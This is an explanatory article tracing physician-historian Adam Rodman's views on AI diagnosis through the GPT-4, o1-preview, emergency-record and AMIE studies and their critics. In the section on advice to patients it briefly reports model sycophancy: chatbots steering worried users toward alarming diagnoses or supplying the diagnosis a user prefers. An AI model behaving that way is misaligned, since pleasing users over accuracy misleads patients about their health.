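# Adam Rodman on whether AI will replace physicians as diagnosticians

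## From doubt to the GPT-4 studies, 2022 to early 2025

Adam Rodman is an internal medicine physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where he directs its AI programmes, and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School. He treats hospital patients, teaches residents (doctors in specialist training) and hosts *Bedside Rounds*, a podcast on the history of medicine. As a historian, he studies medical epistemology, or how doctors come to know what is wrong with a patient. Since 2023 he has also helped run several of the main experiments comparing AI systems with doctors on diagnosis. Colleagues and reporters have asked him what those results mean for doctors as diagnosticians, and his answers have changed as the results came in.

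Most of the experiments test large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn patterns from a huge body of text and write answers by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. The early studies used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 through its chatbot ChatGPT. Later models have long since surpassed its scores. The task is usually to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's illness. Researchers tend to use vignettes, which are case summaries that clinicians prepare for teaching or testing. A harder test is the clinicopathologic conference (CPC), a published mystery case with a known answer. Management reasoning is a different skill from diagnosis. It means deciding what to do for the patient, including tests, treatment and the goals of care.

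### Doubt, and a missed diagnosis

People had been promising computer diagnosis for decades by the time Rodman took up the subject, and he knew that history well. In the 1950s, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted worked through hundreds of CPCs and described a machine that would read a patient's history from punch cards and print a list of diagnoses in order of probability. Some later programs worked. In the podcast episode *R2D2*, Rodman tells how the surgeon Tim de Dombal tried a program called AAPHELP on 552 patients with acute abdominal pain in Leeds in the early 1970s. It was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for senior surgeons, but it failed outside a narrow set of abdominal conditions. A more general program, INTERNIST-I, did well on CPCs but needed more than an hour of data entry per case and was never widely used.

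A few months before ChatGPT appeared in autumn 2022, Rodman published his first book, *Short Cuts: Medicine*, with a last chapter on machine learning. He was hopeful about the technology in general but thought its proponents "drastically underestimated the complexity of diagnosis", as he later recalled in *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* (Rodman, 2024). He would have said then that AI would not soon play a large part in clinical reasoning. He had tried GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and found it good at absurdist poetry, but he didn't see how associations between words would help a system to diagnose. The first ChatGPT did little to change his mind, since it often made things up and could not take in enough text to be useful to a doctor.

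GPT-4 did change Rodman's view. He tried the model on a complex case and then on one of his own, which he had first misdiagnosed and later corrected. He removed the identifying details from his summary and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The model put the correct one first and Rodman's original mistake second. He wondered what would have happened to the patient if he had had the tool six months earlier. But he had picked the case because he had got it wrong, and he wrote that a single anecdote was not going to sway him.

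By September 2023, Rodman was treating replacement as an open question. In the *R2D2* episode, which Bedside Rounds (2023) released on 3 September, his colleague Shani Herzig wondered whether doctors might one day be unnecessary. Rodman replied that until three months before, he had seen no point in considering the idea, given the way doctors form hypotheses and test them in turn. Now, he said, "we need to actually test it".

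### The CPC study

He began with the method that Ledley and Lusted had chosen, the clinicopathological conference (CPC). Harvard teachers introduced the CPC in the early twentieth century, borrowing the idea from legal education. Students receive a case with all the information already collected and follow an expert's reasoning to the diagnosis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* still publishes CPCs.

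Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, started with 80 such cases published in 2021 and 2022. They dropped four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for the model. They pasted each of the remaining 70 into a fresh chat, stopping just before the expert's first response, and asked GPT-4 for a differential ranked by probability. Two physicians scored the lists separately, and a third settled disagreements.

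GPT-4's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 27 cases (39%), and its list included the right answer in 45 (64%). The lists averaged nine diagnoses. Their mean score was 4.2 on a scale where 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis and 0 means nothing on it is close. For one patient with a rare form of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, GPT-4 ranked Valley fever, a fungal infection, first and listed nothing close to the right answer.

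By these numbers, a general chatbot performed about as well as software built for the purpose. In a 2022 study, two older diagnosis programs had found the answer in 58% to 68% of CPCs, though by a looser measure. No doctors took the test, so the results do not show that GPT-4 beats them. In his 2024 essay, Rodman described the study as finding GPT-4 "far better than even the best human physicians", which goes beyond anything in the published letter. A minor concern is that GPT-4 could have seen some of the cases published before September 2021, when most of its training data ended.

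A comparison with physicians followed in April 2024. In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's announcement, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), Rodman said it had become clear early on that LLMs could make diagnoses, but that "there's a lot more to medicine than that". So the researchers graded the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Rodman's slide talk *Towards an AI Second Opinion*, from about the same year, gives the scores on a rubric for clinical reasoning as 9.41 for GPT-4, 7.83 for attending physicians (those who have finished training) and 6.82 for residents. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ. The model also produced more incorrect reasoning, 12% against 3%, all of it minor by Rodman's account. The same slides show that newer models soon surpassed GPT-4's CPC result of 64%, with GPT-4o at 77% and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 83%.

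### Scripts and word associations

Rodman explains these results through cognitive psychology. On this view, doctors store what they know in "scripts", which link an illness to its causes, typical patient and signs, and which they refine with experience. They do not usually calculate the probability of each disease. Sudden shortness of breath brings up one set of scripts, including a clot in the lungs and a massive heart attack. Breathlessness that worsens over a long period brings up another, including heart failure and scarring lung disease. In an example from Rodman's slides, a patient says "I can't breathe" and "it started yesterday", and the doctor compresses this into "acute dyspnea". That phrase activates a group of diagnoses, which the doctor then narrows on finding wheezing without fever.

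During training, a language model learns which words tend to occur together, so a description of symptoms makes the names of certain diseases more likely to come next. Rodman calls this "remarkably similar" to how scripts work. This view reverses his judgement of GPT-3 and fits his account of why earlier programs failed, which is that their builders wrongly assumed doctors reason with formal probabilities.

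This is an analogy, though, and a model could score well on CPCs even if the analogy were wrong. It also covers only part of the job, because in a vignette somebody has already turned "I can't breathe" into "acute dyspnea" and decided which facts to include. Rodman acknowledges in his essay that colleagues he respects think he is deluding himself about "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text without understanding it. He also concedes that studies have confirmed racial and gender bias in the models, and he sees no reason to think that hallucinations, the false statements they produce, will ever disappear completely.

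### The second opinion

In autumn 2024, Rodman proposed an AI second opinion, in which a model gives an independent view of the case to a physician, who still decides. A doctor would order one through the electronic health record, much like a consultation. The argument for it rests on how often doctors err. Rodman cited a study of 2,428 hospital patients who died or went to intensive care, which found a diagnostic error in 23% of them, and a small Dutch study in which a human second opinion produced a new diagnosis for 13% of patients. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that a model's opinion would do the same, and said that anyone who claimed the work was past its infancy "has something to sell". He did not know when in a case the opinion would help most, or which patients would benefit.

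Doctors spend most of the day reading and writing notes on a computer. Rodman's larger hope in the essay was that AI would take over enough of this work for them to attend to patients again. His model was the ship's doctor in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who uses her computer the way he uses a stethoscope. He had made a similar argument on a medical podcast in June 2024. According to NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *AI and the Evolution of Medical Thought with Dr. Adam Rodman* (2024), he spoke of AI's potential to "re-humanize medicine" and warned against misapplying it.

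His example is a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain whose case had stumped the specialists. Late one evening, Rodman asked if she would mind his consulting an AI, and the two of them discussed which items on ChatGPT's list fitted her case. His first hypothesis turned out to be right, so the model did not change the diagnosis. But he wrote that they both felt more confident and more engaged in her care, and that the encounter was "more human". This is his impression of a single case, but it shows how he wanted to use the technology.

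In the slides, Rodman put the limit he then saw more bluntly, writing that LLMs "will never be able to replace human diagnosticians", though he added in parentheses that other AI technologies might. He also listed a worry about deskilling, in which professionals lose ability by relying on a tool.

### Fifty physicians and six cases

Rodman already had a result that did not fit easily with the essay. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, reported a randomised trial of roughly the arrangement he was recommending. The trial, run in late 2023, recruited 50 physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents). All could use their usual references and web searches, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six vignettes.

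The vignettes came from a set of 105 real cases that researchers had used since the 1990s and deliberately never published, which kept them out of GPT-4's training data. The team also replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions, changing "livedo reticularis" to a "purple, red, lacy rash". In one case, a 76-year-old man had pain in his back and legs when he walked, starting a few days after doctors had widened one of his coronary arteries. The diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of arterial plaque break loose and block other vessels.

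Participants named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know whose answers they were scored all of these parts, so the scores measure reasoning as well as the final answer. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

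The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not a large one. The figure for GPT-4 alone comes from a secondary analysis with three runs of the model. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues warned against reading this result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case, and nobody in the trial had to interview a patient.

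Rodman had been confident that the chatbot would help. He said he was "shocked" in The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report. His explanation, after reading the doctors' chat logs, was that they "didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with". His co-author Jonathan Chen, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, also noticed in the logs that many doctors had used ChatGPT as a search engine, asking for instance whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction had realised that they could paste in the whole case.

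Teaching doctors to write better prompts might help if they never saw the good advice, but it will not do much if they saw it and dismissed it. The trial can't show which explanation is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats both as untested hypotheses, and another 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, notes that the study did not identify overconfidence as the cause. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, but the interval runs from −7 to 16.

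### Who should go first

The same research group then changed how doctors and the model worked together. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on the same six vignettes, and in 2026 they published the results as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, mark where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's opinion before forming their own, while the others gave their own answer first and then asked for a second opinion.

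Both arrangements helped. Doctors averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, were also about 9 points higher when the model went first. In the second-opinion group, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

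The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they consulted the model, so part of their gain may come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the redesigned system. But these doctors also had more experience with chatbots, and a facilitator began each session by showing them how to paste in the full vignette, which by itself removes the problem Chen had seen. Still, doctors who had committed to an answer often did revise it, so the stubbornness Rodman described can be overcome.

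The trial also exposed a weakness in Rodman's idea of AI as a second opinion. When the doctor went first, the model tended to repeat the doctor's ideas, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. A second opinion influenced by the first is worth much less, and the remedy is to get the model's diagnoses before showing it the doctor's.

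That leaves the doctor exposed to the opposite influence and to deskilling. In an article excerpted by Longreads, Rodman told the physician and writer Dhruv Khullar that "we're screwed" if people lose the ability to function without tools that are still imperfect. He thought it was safer to train doctors who can use AI and also think without it.

### The management trial

Rodman expected management to be harder for models than diagnosis. In *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), the hospital's account of the next trial, he said that a diagnosis often has a single right answer, whereas management "may have no right answer" and involves choosing between courses of action that all carry risk. A two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper part of a lung, for example, may well be cancer, but the right next step depends on the patient. Immediate biopsy could be right for someone unlikely to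 come back, a scan for someone who dreads an invasive procedure, and repeat imaging for someone with a short life expectancy.

The trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2025. It randomised 92 physicians to work through five vignettes with or without GPT-4, and they received the facts of each case in stages, as they would on a ward. This time, access alone improved scores. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 by itself scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

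It is unclear why an ordinary chatbot should help with management and not with diagnosis. The review *Calibrated Reliance* suggests that the explanation could lie in the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. The scoring does matter, since graders gave credit for good answers and took nothing off for bad ones. A separate analysis of harm gives little support to the hospital's announcement that doctors with AI "made safer decisions". Graders saw a high likelihood of harm in 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, a medium likelihood in 8.5% with it and 11.4% without, and potential for severe harm in 7.7% with it and 7.5% without.

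Mitchell also quotes Rodman on whether the model was adding to the doctors' reasoning or merely getting them to slow down and reflect, which the trial did not settle. Doctors who had the model spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for the extra time reduced their advantage to 5.4 points, and adjusting for the length of their answers reduced it to 3.7. The researchers suggested separating the two effects by adding a group of doctors who would pause and reconsider each case without a model.

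## The reasoning-model results and what Rodman drew from them, 2024 to 2026

The GPT-4 trials were still being published when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Rodman and his colleagues at Harvard and Stanford gave it many of the tests already used on GPT-4. In December 2024 they posted the results as a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, under a title that began "Superhuman performance of a large language model". Rodman wrote on X that he had never promoted one of the group's preprints before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview outperforms doctors in diagnosing tricky medical cases, study finds*. He thought the results mattered enough for medical practice to share quickly. But he also called the work "a benchmarking study" and told readers not to give up their doctor for o1.

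*Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, with Rodman as one of three senior authors. By then the word "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title or abstract. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments. Even that is generous, because some of the model's leads over doctors were not statistically significant.

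### What changed from GPT-4 to o1

GPT-4's list had contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of the 70 CPCs from Rodman's 2023 study, and o1-preview's did in 88.6%. The 64% reported for GPT-4 in 2023 counted only exact matches. The two models scored the same on 48 cases, while o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 on five. One of the 17 was the case of the patient with a rare form of dermatomyositis, for whom GPT-4 had put Valley fever first. The newer model put the right disease first and named the antibody involved.

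The model can score highly even when its first choice is wrong. In one CPC the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. The new model ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, and still got full marks because the scale ignores the order of the list. Over a larger set of 143 CPCs, its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. Accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before the model's training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That difference was not significant, so memorisation probably explains little of the result, although only about a quarter of the cases were recent enough to test this.

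The biggest gain for o1-preview was in management. On the five vignettes from the management trial, its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors using GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with conventional resources. After statistical adjustment, o1-preview led GPT-4 by 41 percentage points (confidence interval 29 to 53). "You don't need statistics to see how well it performed," Rodman wrote when the preprint came out.

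There are reasons to discount this a little. The trial's rubric doesn't penalise bad suggestions, so it favours long answers, and The Decoder reports that the researchers cautioned that o1-preview's detailed replies may have raised its scores. Length seems unlikely to double a score by itself, but it could account for part of the gain. The comparison also wasn't blind, because the graders marked only the new model's answers and the researchers took the other scores from the earlier trial.

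The result counts against Rodman's expectation that models would do worse at management than at diagnosis. Peter Brodeur, the first author, said in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that management requires a doctor to weigh subjective factors as well as the facts of the case, so it was probably no surprise that a reasoning model did better at it. This explanation is plausible, but he gave it after seeing the scores.

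The model also improved at explaining its reasoning. On 20 teaching cases, 78 of 80 o1-preview responses earned a perfect score on a 10-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning, compared with 47 of 80 from GPT-4, 28 of 80 from attending physicians and 16 of 72 from residents.

Other tests showed little or no improvement. On the six older diagnostic vignettes from the 2024 trial, o1-preview scored 97% and GPT-4 had scored 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's score left little room for improvement, and six cases are too few to detect a small gain. The 20-point lead that o1-preview had over doctors with conventional resources also fell just short of statistical significance. There was no clear gain on "cannot-miss" diagnoses either, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider even when they are unlikely. In the teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median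 of 92% of them at the first presentation, not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents did.

Probability estimates barely changed either. For one patient, o1-preview put the chance of pneumonia at 70%, while the published evidence supported 25% to 42%. Doctors' own estimates varied much more widely than either model's. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the gains over earlier models were uneven. Their comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, since the two models differ in other ways.

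### Seventy-six emergency patients

All of these were prepared cases, but a later version of the preprint added an experiment with real hospital records. The researchers randomly picked 80 patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess who had come through the emergency room and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

The researchers took the unedited text of each patient's electronic record at three points in care. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently someone needs a doctor, the record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, a short note and the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, it also included a history, an examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's own reasoning. At admission, the ward or intensive care team added its assessment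 and plan.

Two attending physicians in internal medicine, the full version of o1, and GPT-4o worked from the same text, and each gave up to five possible diagnoses at each point. None of them examined or spoke to the patient. The experiment did not affect anyone's care, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*.

Two more attending physicians, identified in the preprint as Rodman and Zahir Kanjee, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To hide the source, the researchers used software to reduce every answer to a ranked list of disease names in the same format. When the raters had to guess the source, one chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They gave the same score to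 only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, these percentages mean that o1 correctly diagnosed 51 patients and the two doctors 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 correctly diagnosed 62 patients and the better doctor 60. By then the record also included the admitting team's opinion of what was wrong, which probably helped both o1 and the doctors and narrowed the gap.

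Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), an NPR report, describes a case that suggests what a useful second opinion might look like. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested this as the cause.

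But o1 still missed the diagnosis in a third of cases at triage. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study has no analysis of where the model fails. Its errors might be spread evenly, or they might fall mostly on older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. It would be hard to tell which from 76 patients at one hospital.

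### The emergency doctor's objection

Several news outlets reported that AI had outperformed emergency doctors. The day after publication, Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, replied in her newsletter with *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* She answered no, and her simplest reason was that no emergency doctors had taken part. The two physicians were internists, who rarely work at triage and have less practice at listing diagnoses from so little information. She noted that the model led at the two stages where emergency doctors normally take charge, and that its lead disappeared at admission, when internists take over. This pattern fits her explanation, but the doctors may instead have caught up because they had a fuller record by then.

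Panthagani objects mainly to how the study measured performance. An emergency doctor seeing a patient for the first time is trying to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. With chest pain, the doctor will consider a heart attack before heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely. A good emergency doctor's list of five diagnoses may therefore leave out the final diagnosis to make room for deadlier possibilities. That list would score lower in the study, although the doctor had done the job properly. Panthagani would rather know how often a model misses a deadly condition.

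The *Science* paper contains one such measure, and it lends her objection some support. o1-preview had no significant advantage over doctors or GPT-4 on "cannot-miss" diagnoses in the teaching cases. The test was small and used prepared cases, so it doesn't show that the model is unsafe at triage. But there is no comparable figure for the 76 real patients.

Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this when discussing the study's limits. They write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, "and not diagnostic accuracy". They call the experiment a proof of concept for second opinions. Panthagani called the study interesting and worth publishing, and mostly criticised the coverage. NPR later corrected its headline, and TechCrunch changed its headline and added some of her comments.

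She also points out that the model only worked from notes written by the emergency department's nurses and doctors. They had already questioned and examined the patients, ordered tests and decided who should be seen first.

### Rodman's reading

Rodman said the model did so well across the six experiments that the researchers feared people would not believe them, according to Smithsonian magazine. Harvard Magazine reports him saying that the study definitively shows that reasoning models can meet the criteria for making diagnoses at the highest levels of human performance. He told NPR that "the big conclusion for me" was that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

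This answers a serious doubt about the earlier work, that models did well only because someone had tidied up the cases. Nobody had prepared the emergency records for a test, and o1 still did at least as well as the two internists. However, "real-world data" here means clinicians' notes on patients who were ill enough to be admitted. Rodman also acknowledged in the same NPR report that the model would probably have been less impressive with the longer records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

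Rodman is more cautious about what the result means for patients. In June 2026 he told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' performance holds up on real patients' records as well as on vignettes, but that "just deploying it" would not necessarily improve anyone's care. In the earlier GPT-4 diagnosis trial, access to a high-scoring model had barely helped the doctors. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, likewise says in the Science Media Centre's collection that researchers still have to show that these tools help staff make better decisions and avoid harm and unnecessary tests.

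Rodman wants clinical trials to settle this, and he has two uses in mind. One is still the second opinion, and the other is a system that runs in the background over patients' records and warns when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. Doctors wouldn't have to think of asking for the warning, as they do for a second opinion, but the system could raise false alarms. He expects humans to be better at some tasks, AI at others and the two together at the rest, and he says he doesn't know in advance which will be which. On the call with reporters, though, he was firm that the results gave no reason to do without doctors. He admitted to feeling "a little bit queasy" about how people might use the results, according to Vox's *A major new study found AI outperformed doctors in ER diagnosis* (2026).

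### Newer models

The model in the study is now several generations old. In April 2026, Rodman's co-author Thomas Buckley called its release in late 2024 "kind of like ancient history". Newer comparisons cover some of what the *Science* paper left out, including medical images and conversations with patients.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on text and scans from the records of real inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 cases, and all ten models scored significantly higher on average than the diagnoses ward doctors had recorded during routine care. GPT-5.1 did best, but the models differed little, and one that cost about two cents per case came within 5% of the top score. Comparing the models with busy doctors at work is closer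 to ordinary medicine than comparing them with two internists reading charts for a study, but the ward doctors were not writing their notes for a test. The scoring was also done by a jury of three AI models, which the researchers had calibrated against the specialists. Bassett and colleagues remain concerned about occasional unsafe recommendations.

In other studies, models were weak at differential diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes work by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. Newer models tended to do better overall, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6,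 scored 68.1%. Every model did worst at weighing alternative diagnoses, where scores averaged 23 points below those for diagnostic accuracy.

These findings may not contradict the *Science* results. Rodman's group gave a list a high score if it included the true diagnosis, so a list could score well while omitting other conditions a doctor should consider. Those omissions could matter a great deal for Panthagani's patient with chest pain.

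Rodman also helped lead a study in which the AI had to gather the information itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. (Rodman has a research post at Google as well as his hospital job.) Patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat in case it became unsafe, but none had to be stopped. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and in its first three suggestions in 75%.

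Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners in the quality of their diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of their management plans. The clinicians had an advantage because they could read AMIE's list before the visit and then examine the patient. But AMIE had a fairly easy group of patients, as the study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and anyone with more than one main problem. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. Critics had similarly said in 2024 that many of the tests o1-preview suggested were too expensive and impractical for ordinary care.

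## Which parts of the work Rodman leaves to the physician

AMIE questioned its patients by text, so it could not examine them, read their records or hear their voices. Rodman described a similar division of work between doctors and models when he spoke to Narang in June 2026. He said models are very good at collecting a history from the patient and at putting together information that a physician has gathered from other sources. They are "not at all good" at the rest of the investigation, in which Rodman examines and watches his patients, hears the hesitation in their voices, goes through the medical record and calls other people. He considers this work just as important as the parts that models do well.

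The Yale neurologist Lee Schwamm gives an example in *AI is making doctors answer a question*, a 2026 New York Times article published in The Star. A patient woke up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. "Dizzy" could mean that he felt faint or that the room was spinning. The arm could be numb or weak, and people with a partly paralysed arm sometimes call it numb. Schwamm can prick the arm to find out. A chatbot can ask what the patient means by "dizzy" but can't test the arm, so Schwamm is only partly right that it has no way to get such information for itself.

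His argument for the doctor now rests largely on this work, which most of his own experiments could not measure.

### Triadic care and its uses

Rodman wants patient, physician and AI system to share in care, an arrangement he calls triadic care. He used the term in March 2026 on WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*, after a caller described an app his doctor uses to keep in touch with patients. The app asks for the caller's blood pressure and sugar readings and can pass messages to the care team. It once reminded him to test his blood sugar, and he contacted his doctors because it was very high. Rodman said he hoped AI would become "an extension of the relationship you have with your doctor".

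Other people have proposed similar arrangements. Bodenheimer, Salmi and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitating Primary Care*, suggest a triad of patient, clinician and "AI coach". *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, from October 2026, defines each participant's role. The patient contributes goals, experience and risk tolerance. The clinician identifies suitable options, interprets the evidence and takes responsibility for the recommendation, while the AI organises data, estimates outcomes or ranks options. The paper warns that the AI can still sway the decision by changing what the other two see. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which 67% of physicians who had first recommended against treatment changed their minds when an AI suggested the opposite.

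Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for the technology in the *Science* study is the background system that warns doctors of likely errors. But in *Take It From a Doctor* (2026), a New York Times essay advising patients, he writes that models struggle to "pay attention" to large amounts of repetitive text and may do worse when given many years of records. This is a difficulty for an alert system, which would have to work with such records.

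Rodman has also recommended using AI for second opinions since 2024, and he now gets them himself from models that meet privacy rules. In his essay, he writes that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable almost 800,000 people in the United States each year. But according to *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, the Massachusetts Medical Society's report of one of his talks, Rodman said that in several trials clinicians using AI did no better than AI alone, and that human input sometimes made the decision worse. If so, the reason to keep doctors in charge has to be what they learn outside the written case.

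Rodman also wants to change who sees which patients. He told The Star that AI could triage them and let nurse practitioners do more of a primary care doctor's work, so that doctors could see more people with complex needs. In a narrower example from the same article, John Pandolfino, who treats acid reflux at Northwestern University, built a chatbot called GERDBot that questions patients before they get an appointment. Those with worrying symptoms see a doctor right away, and the rest get a call within a week from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Patients used to wait as long as six months. Pandolfino expects AI to make "people like me less and less valuable".

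Rodman does not go that far, but he expects AI to be better than doctors at some tasks, such as keeping to screening guidelines and counselling patients about sleep and eating. Counselling involves talking with patients, so he does not simply assign data to AI and leave all conversation to doctors.

### Advice to patients

Rodman tells patients to use chatbots to prepare for appointments, not to replace them. On WNYC, he gave the example of a man with a bad headache. The man should describe the problem in a line or two and ask the model to question him as a doctor would. He should then ask it for the three most important things to tell his doctor and three questions to ask her. Rodman said patients know the most about their own health but may not know which details distinguish one condition from another.

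In a May 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Rodman cites a study by Andrew Bean in which models identified medical conditions very well on their own but did much worse in conversation with real people. Having the model ask the questions may help, since the patient no longer has to guess what is relevant.

The interview also includes a traffic-light scheme for patients' questions. Green questions depend little on the patient's circumstances, such as the common side effects of a drug or ideas for a diabetic meal plan. Yellow ones, such as making sense of a confusing test result, should involve a doctor as well. Red ones include how to manage a condition and whether the doctor has prescribed the right drug.

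The red category is surprising at first because o1-preview did so well on the management vignettes. Rodman explains that these questions are "highly contextual" and that the models aren't trained for them. The vignettes supplied the context, but a patient at home may not mention another illness or a second drug. The clinic study is consistent with this explanation, because AMIE had less information than the clinicians and proposed plans that were less practical.

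His other reason for caution is sycophancy, the tendency of models to please their users. If someone seems worried about a headache, a model can steer the conversation towards brain cancer. Someone who dislikes a diagnosis may look for a different one, and the model may supply it. Rodman told WNYC that the relationship between patient and doctor is "not just about making somebody happy" but about doing what is best for the patient. He advises people to tell the model why they are asking, and to call their doctor if the conversation makes them more anxious.

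This argument compares a fault in current software, which developers may reduce, with a duty that doctors do not always fulfill. Much of Rodman's case for physicians has a similar mixture. Some of his claims are about what models cannot yet do, and better models could make them false, but his claim that care is a human relationship does not depend on models making mistakes.

### Limits that may not last

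Rodman already grants that models can take a history, and the AMIE study is good evidence that they can. He is an interested party as the study's last author, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient's story, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of the information it still needs, and uses these to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it repeats the story back and invites corrections. Brodeur and colleagues had doctors grade the conversations afterwards, and the doctors found few serious gaps. In the 98 cases analysed, they marked the family history as inadequate in four, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one. The supervising physicians added comments in three chats, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

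Two more patients had to leave the study partway through because they really wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had a mental health problem, and the study excluded both topics. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a text chat can sometimes bring out what a patient has not told the clinic.

Clinicians who had a chance to read AMIE's notes completed 44 surveys. They rated the notes helpful in 75% of them, and in 57% they said the notes had probably or definitely changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking facts, counselling and planning treatment, which is close to what Rodman means by triadic care.

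The diagnostic figures warrant more caution. AMIE's first choice was right in only 56% of cases. Rodman and a colleague scored its lists of possible diagnoses against the final diagnoses, and they knew the lists were AMIE's. The patients also tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and each needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part.

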